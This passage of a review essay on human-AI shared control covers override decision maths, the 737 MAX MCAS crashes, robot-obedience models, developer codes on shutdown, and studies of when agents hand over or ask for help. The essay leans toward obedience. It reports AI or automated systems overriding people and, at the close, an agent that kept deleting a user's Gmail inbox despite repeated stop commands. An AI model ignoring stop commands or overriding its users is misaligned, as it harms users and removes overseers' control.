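A silent repair changes the person's move without telling them. This may be the only option in fast tasks. Lunar Lander runs at 50 frames per second, so a copilot cannot ask permission for every engine burst. Silent repair also avoids interrupting people over corrections they would not care about, such as turning a gripper by two degrees.

However, Reddy and colleagues warn that ignoring a person's input too consistently can make it worse, because the person can no longer see the effects of their own actions and adjust. In the table above, a player who steered left with the engine off would have seen the craft slow down and might have concluded that steering left was enough to slow it. If the copilot stopped helping, the player would repeat the mistake without knowing it was one. Constant help can also deprive people of practice.

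People may also fail to notice that the assistant is responsible for what they see. Schaff and Walter's participants rated the copilot in Lunar Lander as more consistent than the placebo, even though the placebo never did anything. The researchers suggest that participants did not know how the spacecraft behaved without the copilot. A person who mistakes the machine's corrections for the vehicle's normal behaviour cannot judge whether the corrections are good.

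A person cannot always judge a repair by watching the robot move. HERB's users could see it heading for an object but said they could not tell from its motion whether it was right. After seeing it make a mistake, they did not trust the aggressive mode. A person can contest a repair more easily if the robot marks its predicted target on a screen before moving. A guiding force on a steering wheel can also help, because the driver feels the correction and can push against it.

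A web agent usually has time to show its repairs. It can highlight a date it changed, briefly explain why, and offer a button to restore the original. If it changes the date silently, the user may not notice until the form has been submitted, and may type the next date in the same wrong format.

Current design guidance mostly favours this approach. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction*, reviewed 106 papers and recommend that agents and users share the work of recovering from errors. The agent should let users guide it, correct its interpretation or change their own input. The recommendation rests mainly on one experiment with conversational agents, which compared ways of handling wording the agent did not understand. People liked it most when they and the agent shared the effort of learning each other's wording, less when only the agent adapted,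 and least when only they had to.

The agent in that experiment misunderstood people, so the result is only indirect evidence of how an agent should correct people's mistakes. Other findings in the review are more relevant. Agents lose less trust by failing to act than by acting wrongly, which is a reason to leave a puzzling move alone or ask about it. People can also adapt to predictable errors but not to random ones, so an agent should correct the same kind of entry the same way each time.

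Visible repair has drawbacks too. Zhu and colleagues note that people have little patience for non-urgent interruptions, and that too much explanation makes work less efficient. An agent that asked about every misplaced comma would be worse than one that fixed them and listed the changes at the end. But if the user has chosen an expensive toothpaste and the agent suspects a mistake, it should ask before changing the order. The user can answer easily, but might not notice a silent change until the wrong toothpaste arrives.

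## Overriding the partner and giving control back

Overriding a partner is easiest to justify when their move would almost certainly cause a large loss, there is no time to ask, and nobody disputes the goal. All three conditions hold when a driver has not noticed that the car in front is braking, since avoiding a crash matters more than reaching any destination. An agent that doubts a toothpaste order, by contrast, has time to ask and wait for an answer. Overriding the club player's knight move would also be much harder to justify, even if the rules of the game allowed it, because the move only reduces the team's chances of winning. If a softer correction would prevent the loss, an override takes more control from the partner than necessary.

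### Warning the driver or acting for them

*Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) compares warnings with automatic action in two driving situations. In one, the car ahead brakes hard and the driver does not react. If the computer classifies the traffic as unsafe and detects that the driver is not braking, it either sounds a warning or applies the brakes itself.

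Let $U$ mean that the situation is unsafe and $N$ that the driver is taking no action, with quotation marks for the computer's judgement of each. If the two judgements fail independently, the chances of preventing an accident are

$$P_{\text{action}} = P(\text{“}U\text{”} \mid U)\;P(\text{“}N\text{”} \mid N)$$

$$P_{\text{warning}} = P(\text{“}U\text{”} \mid U)\;P(\text{“}N\text{”} \mid N)\;P(\text{driver reacts} \mid \text{warning})$$

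If each judgement is right 99% of the time and drivers react in time to 80% of warnings, automatic braking prevents 98% of the accidents and warnings prevent 78%. Braking can never do worse than warnings on this measure, because the formulas differ only in that warnings also depend on the driver reacting in time.

When the road is clear, the computer is as likely to brake by mistake as to warn by mistake, but a needless warning is only annoying, while needless emergency braking may get the car hit from behind. Waiting for more evidence can reduce these mistakes, but it also leaves the driver less time to react to a warning, which strengthens the case for automatic braking.

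In the other situation, the driver is about to change lanes in front of a faster car. The computer has to infer this intention, for instance from frequent glances at the side mirror, and then check the lane. It can respond with a warning, "soft protection", which stiffens the steering wheel but still lets the driver turn it, or "hard protection", which ignores the driver's steering for a while. Hard protection prevents the most accidents, but it blocks a safe lane change if the computer is wrong about the lane. Soft protection would only make the driver steer harder in that case.

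Mistakes are also more likely here than with braking. A computer can easily detect a foot on the brake pedal but has to guess what the driver intends, and drivers with different skills disagree about which gaps are safe.

Inagaki and Sheridan describe driving-simulator experiments in which drivers readily accepted automatic braking. Drivers did not fully accept hard protection, which blocks the driver's action, although it prevented more accidents than warnings did. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people accept a machine that does what they failed to do, but may resist one that stops them from doing what they want. Bad experiences with false alarms cannot explain the resistance, because the computer never made a mistake in these experiments.

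### When most overrides are mistakes

A very accurate detector can still be wrong most of the times it overrides the partner, because overrides are rarely needed. Suppose 1% of situations need an override, and the detector catches 99% of those but also raises a false alarm in 2% of the others. In 10,000 situations, it would override the partner correctly 99 times and wrongly 198 times.

| | Override needed | Override not needed | Total |
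|---|---|---|---|
| The AI overrides | 99 | 198 | 297 |
| The AI does nothing | 1 | 9,702 | 9,703 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 99 of the 297 overrides, or one in three, are warranted. The detector raises a false alarm in only 2% of safe situations, but safe situations outnumber dangerous ones 99 to 1. If only 0.1% of situations needed an override, about one override in 21 would be warranted. If 1% needed one, as in the original example, designers would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.11% for nine in ten overrides to be warranted.

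Even when an AI makes two mistaken overrides for every warranted one, overriding is still better than doing nothing if a warranted override prevents more than twice the harm a mistaken one causes. A car crash is usually far more than twice as bad as a needless jolt of the brakes. Cancelling a user's correct order twice to fix one wrong order is much harder to defend.

Overriding also has to be better than warning. Suppose a crash does 100 units of harm, a needless override 10 and a needless warning 1. Over the 10,000 situations, overriding prevents a net $99 \times 100 - 198 \times 10 = 7{,}920$ units of harm. If people heed 70% of warnings, warning prevents a net 6,732, so the AI should override. If they heed 90%, warning prevents 8,712, so it should warn. The two are equal when people heed 82%.

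That percentage can fall as false alarms accumulate. De Winter and colleagues note that a sensitive warning system leaves people time to respond but produces false alarms, and that people who come to distrust it may ignore it or switch it off. An AI that warns too often may therefore make overrides necessary, because its partner stops heeding its warnings.

### Overriding only when it helps under every goal

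An AI that does not know its partner's goal can still recognise some actions as bad for every goal the partner might have. McMahan, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Shared Autonomy with IDA*, build an intervention rule on this idea. Their copilot proposes an alternative to each of the person's commands. The system carries out the person's command unless the copilot's action $a_c$ is better than the person's action $a_h$ under all goals in a set $G$. It calculates

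$$A = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} \operatorname{sign}\big(Q_g(s,a_c) - Q_g(s,a_h)\big)$$

and overrides only if $A = 1$. As before, $Q_g$ is an action's value if the person has goal $g$. The sign is $+1$ where the copilot's action is better and $-1$ where it is worse.

Suppose a person is landing a spacecraft at one of three sites, and the copilot does not know which. The actions might have these values.

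| | Left site | Middle site | Right site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level craft, person steers left | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| Level craft, copilot would steer right | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Tipping craft, person steers left | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Tipping craft, copilot would straighten it | 7 | 8 | 7 |

When the craft is level, the copilot's action is better for two landing sites and worse for one, so $A = 1/3$ and the person keeps control. When the craft is tipping over, straightening it is better wherever the person wants to land, so the copilot overrides them.

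McMahan and colleagues tested the rule with eight people playing Lunar Lander. The participants also flew alone and with a copilot that applied Yoneda and colleagues' noise-based method to every command. The participants did not know which version they were using.

| | Landed at the right site | Landed elsewhere | Ran out of time | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 14.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 85.8% |
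| Copilot always active | 68.2% | 14.4% | 13.8% | 3.6% |
| Copilot limited by the rule | 91.7% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 8.2% |

With the rule, people succeeded far more often and felt more in control than with the constant copilot, but they also crashed more than twice as often. By these figures, the constant copilot would be better if a crash were more than about six times as bad as landing in the wrong place or running out of time. That is a reasonable assumption for a real aircraft, but not for a game.

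The rule also protects skilled partners. In a simulated arm-reaching task, an expert pilot hit 18.8 targets a minute both alone and with the rule, but none with the constant copilot, which apparently could not infer the exact target from the pilot's commands. A pilot whose commands were sometimes random went from 1.6 targets a minute to 3.3.

McMahan and colleagues prove that the rule does not lower the expected result of a nearly perfect pilot, and that with a very bad pilot, the team does at least as well as if the copilot always acted. Most people fall between these extremes, where neither guarantee applies.

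Another limit is that the rule counts goals regardless of how much an override would help or hurt under each one. A single far-fetched goal can therefore block an override that would prevent a crash under all the others, and a tiny improvement under every goal is enough to trigger an override. McMahan and colleagues suggest giving likelier goals more weight in future versions.

The values also come from an expert program trained in simulation, and are calculated as if that program will make every later move. As in tag-team chess, using them can favour an action that the person cannot follow up. Outside a game, the designer may also be unable to list the goals. When the researchers replaced the real goals in the arm task with a range of positions the arm might reach next, the erratic pilot still improved, to 2.9 targets a minute. A web agent has no simple substitute like this. Leaving a required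 field blank is a mistake for anyone who wants to submit the form, but buying the expensive ticket may not be, because the user may have a good reason to choose it.

### Two systems that override pilots

The collision-avoidance system Auto GCAS compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. It takes over only when the pilot has almost no time left to avoid the ground, then rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and returns control. The pilot can cancel the manoeuvre. The system's developers ranked "do no harm" as their first requirement, "do not impede" the pilot second and avoiding collisions third.

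Acting late gives the pilot as much time as possible to react and gives the system time to rule out a false alarm. Automatic emergency braking in cars also acts late. According to de Winter and colleagues, it may wait until a collision is 0.8 seconds away. Abbink, one of those colleagues, argues that people do not come to depend on such a system, because no driver holds down the accelerator and trusts the car to stop.

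The Boeing 737 MAX had a very different kind of override, a function called MCAS, which Boeing added so that the aircraft would handle like earlier 737s when its nose was high. If the angle between the wing and the oncoming air seemed too large, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down.

Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2019), in its final report on Lion Air flight 610, found that MCAS relied on a single angle sensor, which read about 21 degrees too high on that flight. The crew countered MCAS more than 20 times, but each time it could push the nose down again five seconds after they stopped adjusting the stabiliser. Their manuals and training did not cover MCAS, which made it harder for them to respond. The aircraft crashed in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019 after MCAS again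 acted on a false reading, killing 157 people.

Checking the same broken sensor again gave MCAS no new evidence that the nose was too high. The pilots' resistance was new evidence, and it pointed the other way. Suppose that one override in three is warranted, as in the earlier example, and that people fight 90% of mistaken overrides but only 20% of warranted ones. After the person resists, the probability that the override was warranted is

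$$\frac{\tfrac13 \times 0.2}{\tfrac13 \times 0.2 + \tfrac23 \times 0.9} = 0.1$$

An AI that repeats an override after its partner has undone it is therefore more likely to be wrong than it was the first time. It should at least look for a separate source of information before trying again.

*Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (US Federal Aviation Administration, 2020) describes how Boeing addressed these faults while keeping the override. MCAS now compares two sensors and switches off for the rest of the flight if they disagree too much. It acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and pilots can always hold the nose up against it with the control column alone.

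### Returning control to someone who was not watching

Auto GCAS acts for only a few seconds, so a conscious pilot usually still knows the situation when control returns. After a long period of automatic control, the person may have lost track of the situation. de Winter and colleagues describe this as a loss of situation awareness, which means failing to notice what matters, understand it or foresee what will happen next. People can also lose track of what the machine is doing. For example, a driver who wrongly believes the car is still steering may do nothing.

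The workload can also jump, because someone who has had nothing to do for an hour may have to interpret several alarms, work out what went wrong and take over, all at once. Their skills may also have faded. In a 1958 experiment, people who had learned to keep a model plane level and pointing straight ahead performed worse for about the first 15 minutes when they returned after one or two years without practice. Evidence that automation itself causes such a decline is scarcer and mostly correlational. Automation also doesn't always reduce awareness, since drivers who want to stay attentive can use the mental capacity it frees to watch the road.

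A car that returns control mid-journey has to warn the driver early enough for them to refocus on driving. Researchers have measured drivers' takeover times in at least 129 experiments, and discussions of these systems typically assume that drivers need 10 to 30 seconds. In 2021, Mercedes-Benz announced a system that gave 10 seconds' notice and worked only on certain motorway sections at up to 60 km/h. A car travels 167 metres in 10 seconds at 60 km/h and 333 metres at 120 km/h, so to give the same notice at the higher speed, the system has to detect situations it can't handle from twice as far away.

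Conditional driving automation, a level defined by the engineering body SAE, depends on such handbacks. The driver need not drive while the system is on but has to respond promptly to a request to take over. Inagaki and Sheridan (2018), in *A critique of the SAE conditional driving automation definition*, derive the best design for that request and conclude that the definition is incomplete and that SAE's list lacks at least one important level of automation.

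Abbink would avoid the problem by having the driver and the car share control. In his preferred design, the driver never stops steering, and the car helps by applying a guiding force to the steering wheel. He points to an experiment in which the car's sensors failed without warning just before a curve. Drivers who had shared control stayed in their lane, while every driver whose car had been driving itself went off the road.

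De Winter replies that such failures are rare, and that keeping a person involved preserves human error. He uses results from a simulator study of emergency steering to estimate the crashes in 1,000 emergencies, assuming the automation steers correctly in 99% of them and into oncoming traffic in the rest. He gets 10 crashes if the car takes over completely, 55 if it guides the driver with strong forces on the wheel, and 228 if it uses weak ones. Shared control may also lose some of its safety benefit if people drive faster with it. In one study, people drove at 113 km/h with steering guidance and 106 km/h without.

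De Winter and Abbink are partly arguing about different situations. De Winter's figures concern brief emergencies in which the car can nearly always determine the right response, while Abbink's example concerns ordinary driving in which the automation suddenly fails. Petermeijer, the third author, concludes that trading control suits structured surroundings where the car can give plenty of notice or reach safety on its own. He prefers sharing control where the automation's limits are harder to predict, but warns that there is little evidence that having their hands on the wheel keeps drivers attentive. The paper's curves comparing the two approaches are hypothetical.

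In chess, the AI can choose the position it hands back, although there is no equivalent of a driver keeping a hand on the wheel. In the earlier example, the human found the right reply 40% of the time after the sharp move and 80% after the quiet one. Suppose someone who has not been following the game finds the right reply only 20% and 50% of the time. The sharp move is then worth 0.42 to the team and the quiet move 0.70, so the quiet move's advantage grows from 0.19 to 0.28. An AI that has been in control for a while should therefore adapt to the human most carefully just before it returns control. Each transfer also has a switching cost, which is a reason not to take control for trivial gains.

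### Disobeying an order that seems mistaken

Some overrides involve refusing an order instead of replacing a movement. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, model a person who gives a robot an order at each step, which the robot may follow or ignore. Both want the same outcome, but only the person knows exactly what that is, and the person sometimes gives the wrong order. The robot uses the orders to estimate how much the person values each feature of an outcome, such as its price or speed. The robot's autonomy advantage is the average reward it gains by choosing for itself:

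$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s, a_{\text{robot}}) - R(s, a_{\text{order}})\big]$$

A robot that always obeys has $\Delta = 0$, so it can never do better than the person's own decisions. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot that has a correct model and picks the best action given all the orders so far does at least as well on average as an obedient one. If the person never errs, this robot always obeys. If the person does err, the robot gains something, and as it learns what they want, it comes to follow only the orders that are best. When the person errs more often, the robot has more to gain, but it learns what they want more slowly because their orders are less reliable evidence.

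The proof depends on the model being right. An agent that books flights might assume that people care only about low prices and short journeys. Suppose its user orders a longer, more expensive flight because it leaves after their child's school day ends. No weighting of price and journey time explains this choice, so the agent treats it as a mistake and books another flight. More orders like this would not help, because the agent has no way to represent the user's reason.

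In simulations, robots whose model of people's preferences left out some of the features people cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots whose model included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still gained from their autonomy. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few. Misjudging how often the person errs can do less harm, because if the person errs in the noisy way the researchers assume, a standard estimation method leads to the same actions whatever error rate the robot assumes.

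They also propose a way for the robot to detect a bad model. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether it would have chosen the same action if that order were its only evidence. If its model is adequate and it uses their estimation method, it nearly always would have. Frequent disagreement suggests that the model lacks something, so the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this check improved results when features were missing and did not worsen them in the long run when no features were missing.

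Overriding even a modest share of good orders can cancel the benefit of correcting bad ones. Suppose 80% of a person's orders are right and each wrong action loses 10 points. A robot that always obeys loses an average of 2 points per order. A robot that corrects half of the bad orders but wrongly overrides 10% of the good ones loses 1.8. If it overrides 15% of the good ones, it loses 2.2, which is worse than always obeying. Mistakes on good orders add up quickly because good orders are four times as common as bad ones.

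Milli and colleagues also treat each decision as separate from the next. In their model, a person does not become annoyed, start fighting the robot's actions or switch it off when it disobeys. They conclude that robots should eventually learn when to disobey, but that for now designers should make robots err on the side of obedience.

### What developers' rules require

AI developers now publish rules on when their models must give way to people. Microsoft released a draft code of conduct for its own models on 14 September 2026. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) reports that, under the draft, models would not be allowed to resist correction, modification or complete shutdown by authorised people. They would also have to stay within the bounds their operators request and could not expand their goals themselves. If a model delegated work to other AI systems, those systems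 would have to obey shutdown instructions too. Otherwise, a user might stop one agent while another kept filling in a form.

Under the draft, a model would also have to count any violation of the code as a failure, even if breaking a rule helped it finish the job, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training when it was published, and planned to release a revised version late in 2026 to guide development from 2027. There is therefore no evidence yet of how well models would follow it.

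OpenAI revised its rules, the Model Spec, in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* makes faithfulness to human intent their foundation. Under these rules, models should serve what people value and normally treat instructions as the best guide to it, within limits set by OpenAI and under human oversight. This leaves some room for the kind of inference that Milli and colleagues study, since an instruction can be a poor guide to what someone wants.

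This kind of inference is riskier when the instruction is to stop. People most need to stop an AI when its model of them or of the world is wrong, which is also when its judgement about whether to obey is least reliable. Obeying also usually does little harm, because a person who stops a web agent by mistake can start it again. The same reasoning supports letting the person decide to continue, as AlphaGo's human partner did in 2017 by refusing its resignation.

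An AI that must stop when told to can still refuse other orders. Microsoft's draft forbids its models from helping with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, whatever users or operators want. It also matters whether the person taking control is authorised. Milli and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should yield when its owner takes over in snow, but should not let a child switch it to manual driving by accident.

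Stopping in the middle of a movement can itself be dangerous. If a person tells the machine to stop, a car that cuts its engine halfway through a lane change could cause a crash, and a robot arm that goes limp while holding boiling water could scald someone. Designers therefore need to decide beforehand how the machine should stop safely in each state. They can also agree with the person beforehand on when the machine may take control in an emergency, how long it may keep control and how the person can cancel the override.

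## When to switch control, and how computer-use agents do it

An emergency takeover is worthwhile even if switching takes a lot of time and attention, because it prevents a large loss. In ordinary work, where the AI may be only slightly better than the human at the next few steps, it should take control only if the improvement outweighs the time and attention the team loses by switching.

Suppose the team gains 0.05 more per step when the AI is in control than when the human is, and loses 0.2 with each switch. The team loses 0.4 by switching to the AI and back, so switching is worthwhile only if the AI keeps control for more than $0.4/0.05 = 8$ steps. If the task ends before the AI has to hand control back, the team loses only 0.2, and more than four steps is enough.

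The right choice can therefore depend on who already has control. Suppose the AI is better for the next six steps and the human is better after that. If the human has control now, switching to the AI and back would lose 0.4 to gain 0.3, so the human should continue. If the AI has control now, it will have to hand over once anyway, so it should do so after the six steps.

### Learning who should act

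Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans*, combine these considerations into one total cost. At each step $t$, a switching policy takes the state $s_t$ and whoever acted last, $d_{t-1}$, and picks who acts now, $d_t$. That party then chooses an action $a_t$ by its own policy. Over a task of $L$ steps, the cost is

$$C = \sum_{t=1}^{L}\Big[\,k(s_t,a_t) + u(d_t) + w(d_{t-1}\to d_t)\,\Big]$$

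Here $k$ is the cost to the task itself, such as damage to the car, $u$ is the cost of using that party, and $w$ is the cost of switching, which is zero if the same party continues. If each step of human control also had an attention cost of 0.03, the AI's advantage in the earlier example would grow to 0.08 per step, and it would be worthwhile for the AI to take over for stretches longer than five steps.

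Usually nobody knows in advance how the human drives or how road conditions will change, so the algorithm learns both over many repetitions of the task.

1. It counts how often each party chose each action in each state, and which state followed.
2. From the counts it calculates a range of plausible probabilities, which narrows as the data accumulate.
3. It assumes the most favourable values in those ranges and works backwards from the last step to find the cheapest switching policy.
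4. It uses that policy for one run of the task, adds the new observations and starts again.

Because the algorithm is optimistic, it gives control to a party whose ability is still uncertain and learns how good that party is. On a real road, this could cause a crash, so a designer would want to do most of the learning in a simulator.

The algorithm's regret is its extra cost compared with the best switching policy. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues prove that, with high probability, total regret over $T$ steps grows no faster than about $\sqrt{T}$. If $T$ quadruples, the bound on total regret doubles and the bound on average regret per step halves. The bound is too loose to predict the actual regret. For the driving test below, it is about 14.5 million before constants and logarithms, while hitting another car at every step would give a total cost of only 2 million.

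The test simulates a car that moves forward for ten steps on a three-lane road. The penalty is 2 for driving over grass, 4 for driving over a stone and 10 for hitting a car. The machine learned to drive on roads that started without traffic, where it is nearly perfect. The simulated human estimates the penalty for each square ahead with some random error, so they drive worse than the machine on a quiet road but are generally more reliable in traffic.

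Over 20,000 drives, the algorithm learned to let the machine drive on quiet roads and to switch to the human as traffic increased. When neither switching nor human control was penalized, it switched to the human more often in heavy traffic. A standard learning algorithm did about as well with one human driver, but the new algorithm was clearly better with ten different drivers because it learns about the road separately from the drivers and can reuse that knowledge for all ten.

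The model assumes that switching does not change how people act, and Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues acknowledge that this is often false. Suppose a person who gets control back does 0.05 worse than usual on each of the next three steps. That adds 0.15 to the cost of the round trip, and the AI now needs more than 11 steps, instead of 8, to justify taking over. A designer can add a fixed loss like this to the switching cost. But if people lose track of the task gradually, the model's state must also include how long ago the human last acted.

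### Taking back control after a run of errors

An agent that has just made a mistake may be more likely to make another, for example because it goes on to rely on its own false claim. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, model a project that a human can either direct with AI help or leave to an autonomous agent. They represent the agent's errors by a Hawkes process, in which every event temporarily raises the rate of further events. For a single type of error, the rate at time $t$ is

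$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{t_k < t} \phi(t - t_k)$$

where $\mu$ is the normal rate, the $t_k$ are the times of past errors, and $\phi$ is the extra risk from each, which fades with time. Suppose an agent normally makes 0.2 errors an hour, and each error adds 0.6 to the rate, an effect that halves every hour. If it made one error an hour ago and another just now, the rate is $0.2 + 0.3 + 0.6 = 1.1$ an hour. After three hours without an error, it is back to about 0.3. The case for taking control is strongest right after a cluster of errors, and the case for handing it back grows during a quiet period.

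The full model has two types of error, false beliefs about the project and invalid actions, and each can make the other more likely. While the human is in charge, their checking weakens the effect of past errors. The model gives the human a penalty for their own work, for checking and for each switch. The human controls how likely a switch is at each moment but not exactly when it happens, so the model does not cover emergency stops.

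Yan and colleagues trained a switching policy in a simulator and compared it with policies that never switch. Higher scores are better, and the scores are negative because penalties exceed benefits.

| Policy | AI in control at the start | Human in control at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Learned switching, with memory of when errors happened | −93.6 | −94.7 |
| Learned switching, without that memory | −95.0 | −97.2 |
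| AI always in control | −98.1 | |
| Human always in control | | −96.0 |

When the human started in control, the learned policy without this memory did worse than never switching. So a flexible rule for switching control can do worse than a fixed one if it doesn't use the relevant evidence.

How often the human ended up in charge depended heavily on the settings. When the AI started in control, the figure was 46.4% of the time. It fell to 0.9% when past errors had half their normal effect on the error rate, and rose to 73.6% when they had 1.5 times that effect. Raising the fixed cost of human work from 0.75 to 1.25 times its normal level cut the human's share from 76.0% to 13.7%. With a higher switching fee, whichever party started in control kept it longer, as in the six-step example.

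The researchers built this simulator so that errors cluster and checking helps. To see whether real agents' errors also cluster, they tested whether past errors help predict later ones in records of coding agents and in a benchmark of multi-step tasks. Past errors improved the predictions in both, but the coding sessions used for testing contained only 52 errors, and the researchers call the analysis exploratory.

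Errors could also cluster because some tasks are harder than others. A cluster would then still be a good reason for a human to take over, but correcting the earlier errors would not make the agent safer. The human should hand back control when the hard part is finished, even if the last error was recent.

### How often to check an agent's work

A person can also leave the agent in control and check its work at intervals. For *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) first watched eight people supervise commercial agents. When the final result looked wrong, people usually read the agent's history from the beginning to find the first mistake, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid everything from that point. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end, but one said "I'd rather do it myself" if they had to check every step.

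The researchers turned this pattern into a formula for the expected time a task will still take. Suppose the user has confirmed that everything up to step $i$ is correct and will check next at step $j$. Then

$$T(i,j) = t_{\text{check}} + P_{\text{ok}}\,T^*(j) + \sum_{m=i+1}^{j} P_m\,\big[\,t_{\text{find}} + t_{\text{fix}} + t_{\text{redo}} + T^*(m-1)\,\big]$$

$P_{\text{ok}}$ is the probability that the agent makes no mistake between the two checks, and $P_m$ is the probability that its first mistake comes at step $m$. The times in brackets are for finding the mistake, explaining the correction, and redoing steps $m$ to $j$. $T^*(k)$ is the expected time remaining after step $k$ if the user checks at the best possible points from then on. A program can find those points by working backwards from the end of the task.

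For example, suppose a task has ten steps of ten seconds each and the agent goes wrong at step 2. If the user checks only at the end, the agent must redo nine steps, which takes 90 seconds. If the user also checks after step 5, the agent redoes only four steps, which takes 40 seconds. If the agent goes wrong at step 9 instead, it redoes two steps either way, so the check after step 5 saves no work.

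In the main experiment, 48 people supervised a simulated agent that shopped, edited images and played Overcooked. The calculated checks cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds (13.5%) compared with checking only at the end. They saved about 29% when the mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the extra checks.

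Every task in this comparison contained a mistake. By the success rates the researchers assumed, a real agent would finish about a third of such tasks without one. Extra checks only add time to those tasks, so the average saving would be smaller. In the tests with people, the researchers compared their schedule only with a single check at the end, so the experiment does not show how much better it is than, say, checking every fourth step.

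The formula counts only time. By this measure, an agent that gets 99% of its steps right should rarely stop for a check, but a person may still want to check before the agent deletes files or buys a flight. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions require a check before such actions, however reliable the agent is.

### When people step in

When people use web agents, they often decide for themselves when to step in, usually to repair the AI's work. Guo and colleagues collected CowCorpus, a set of 400 sessions in which 20 people each used a web agent for ten assigned tasks and ten of their own. On average, people did 1.6 of the 8.7 steps in an assigned task and 0.9 of the 7.0 steps in a task of their own.

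People interrupted the agent to correct it, to steer it towards their preferences and to do what it couldn't. Some also stopped it before anything had gone wrong, particularly if a mistake would be impossible to undo or the agent had already failed at the task once. An agent that watches only for its own errors would not predict these early interruptions.

The researchers measured how often, how much and how late each user stepped in. They also measured each user's handback rate, the share of interventions after which the agent acted again. They then sorted the users into four groups.

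| Style | When they stepped in | What happened to control afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-off | Rarely or never | The agent did nearly everything |
| Takeover | Rarely, usually late | They tended to keep it (low handback rate) |
| Hands-on | Often, fairly late | They regularly alternated with the agent (medium) |
| Collaborative | Selectively, and earlier | They consistently gave it back (high) |

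The handback rate depends partly on when people step in. Someone who makes only the last click of a task counts as having kept control, because the agent has nothing left to do. The takeover group may therefore include people who would have handed back control if they had stepped in earlier.

Guo and colleagues then trained language models to predict, before each of the agent's steps, whether the user would intervene. They tested the models on 251 steps, and users intervened at 37 of them. The counts in the table are calculated from the rates they report.

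| Predictor | Interventions predicted, out of 37 | False alarms | Steps predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts that the user will not step in | 0 | 0 | 85.3% |
| Gemma 27B, untrained | 34 | 188 | 23.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, untrained | 12 | 55 | 68.1% |
| Gemma 27B, trained on CowCorpus | 8 | 8 | 85.3% |

Guo and colleagues report that training improved accuracy by 61.4 to 63.4 percentage points over untrained versions of the same models, which gave a false alarm at most steps. The trained Gemma model is no more accurate than always predicting no intervention. It is more useful, because half of its warnings are right, but it misses 29 of the 37 interventions. All these models are from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones may well do better.

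The researchers also added a trained predictor to the web agent so that it asked the user to step in only when an intervention seemed likely. Sixteen people rated this agent 36.8% higher on average than the original 20 users rated the earlier one. But the two groups gave their ratings at different times and had only four people in common. The new agent also interrupted people less, so they may have liked it for having fewer interruptions rather than better-timed ones.

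### Agents that don't ask for help

If agents could tell when they were about to fail, people would not need to watch them. *ProSoftArena* (2026), a benchmark of agents in professional software, tested this with tasks in VSCode, a code editor. In one condition, an expert watched the agent, took over when it went badly wrong, then handed control back. In the other, the agent could ask the expert to perform an action for it.

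| GPT-5 on the harder VSCode tasks | Success rate | Human interventions per task | Human working time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 26.7% | 0 | 0 |
| Expert takes over and hands back | 73.3% | 2.9 | 47.5 seconds |
| Agent may ask for help | 33.3% | 0.3 | 2.7 seconds |

Less than a minute of an expert's work, not counting the time the expert spent watching, nearly tripled the success rate. When the agent could decide whether to ask for help, it asked on fewer than one task in three. It never asked on the easier tasks, even though it failed 44% of them. A weaker model, Qwen2.5-VL, showed the same pattern.

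GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, so these rates do not describe current agents. The comparison still shows why an agent's ability to do a task and its ability to recognise when to hand over need separate tests. Until an agent passes both tests, scheduled checks are safer than relying on it to ask.

### Guiding the user instead of acting

Sometimes an agent has to give the user a turn because only the user can take the next step. A support agent can turn on roaming in the phone company's records, for example, but cannot switch off airplane mode on the user's phone. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on such cases. The agent has 13 tools for the company's system, and a user simulated by another language model has 30 for the phone. Only one of them acts or sends a message at a time, and a program checks at the end whether the phone works.

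The researchers compared this with a version in which the agent controls all the tools. Having to guide the user lowered GPT-4.1's success rate by 18 percentage points, to 34%, and o4-mini's by 25 points, to 42%. In a third version, the agent received the full list of correct actions for both sides and only had to get the user to carry out their part. Both models did better with the list, so working out the solution was also part of the difficulty.

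Guiding someone probably accounts for only part of the drop. An agent working alone received a written summary of the problem and of what would count as success, but an agent working with a user had to find these out. In 3 of the 50 conversations the researchers examined, the simulated user also made mistakes serious enough to prevent success.

These scores date from mid-2025 and are now out of date. The comparison is worth repeating with current models, because getting better at working alone may not make a model better at guiding someone else. It should also include real users. The simulated user could play a confused retired librarian, but Barres and colleagues note that the test does not explicitly model the gap in knowledge between an expert and a novice. An agent has to adapt to that gap when it chooses which step to ask for next and how to explain it.

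### When users cannot get control back

In all these experiments, a person who wants control can get it. Outside the laboratory, people sometimes can't. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 publicly reported incidents into 12 kinds of failure. In one kind, called intervention or handoff failure, someone notices a problem and tries to stop the agent or transfer its work to a human, but does not regain control. For example, an agent called OpenClaw started deleting a user's Gmail inbox and carried on despite repeated commands to stop.

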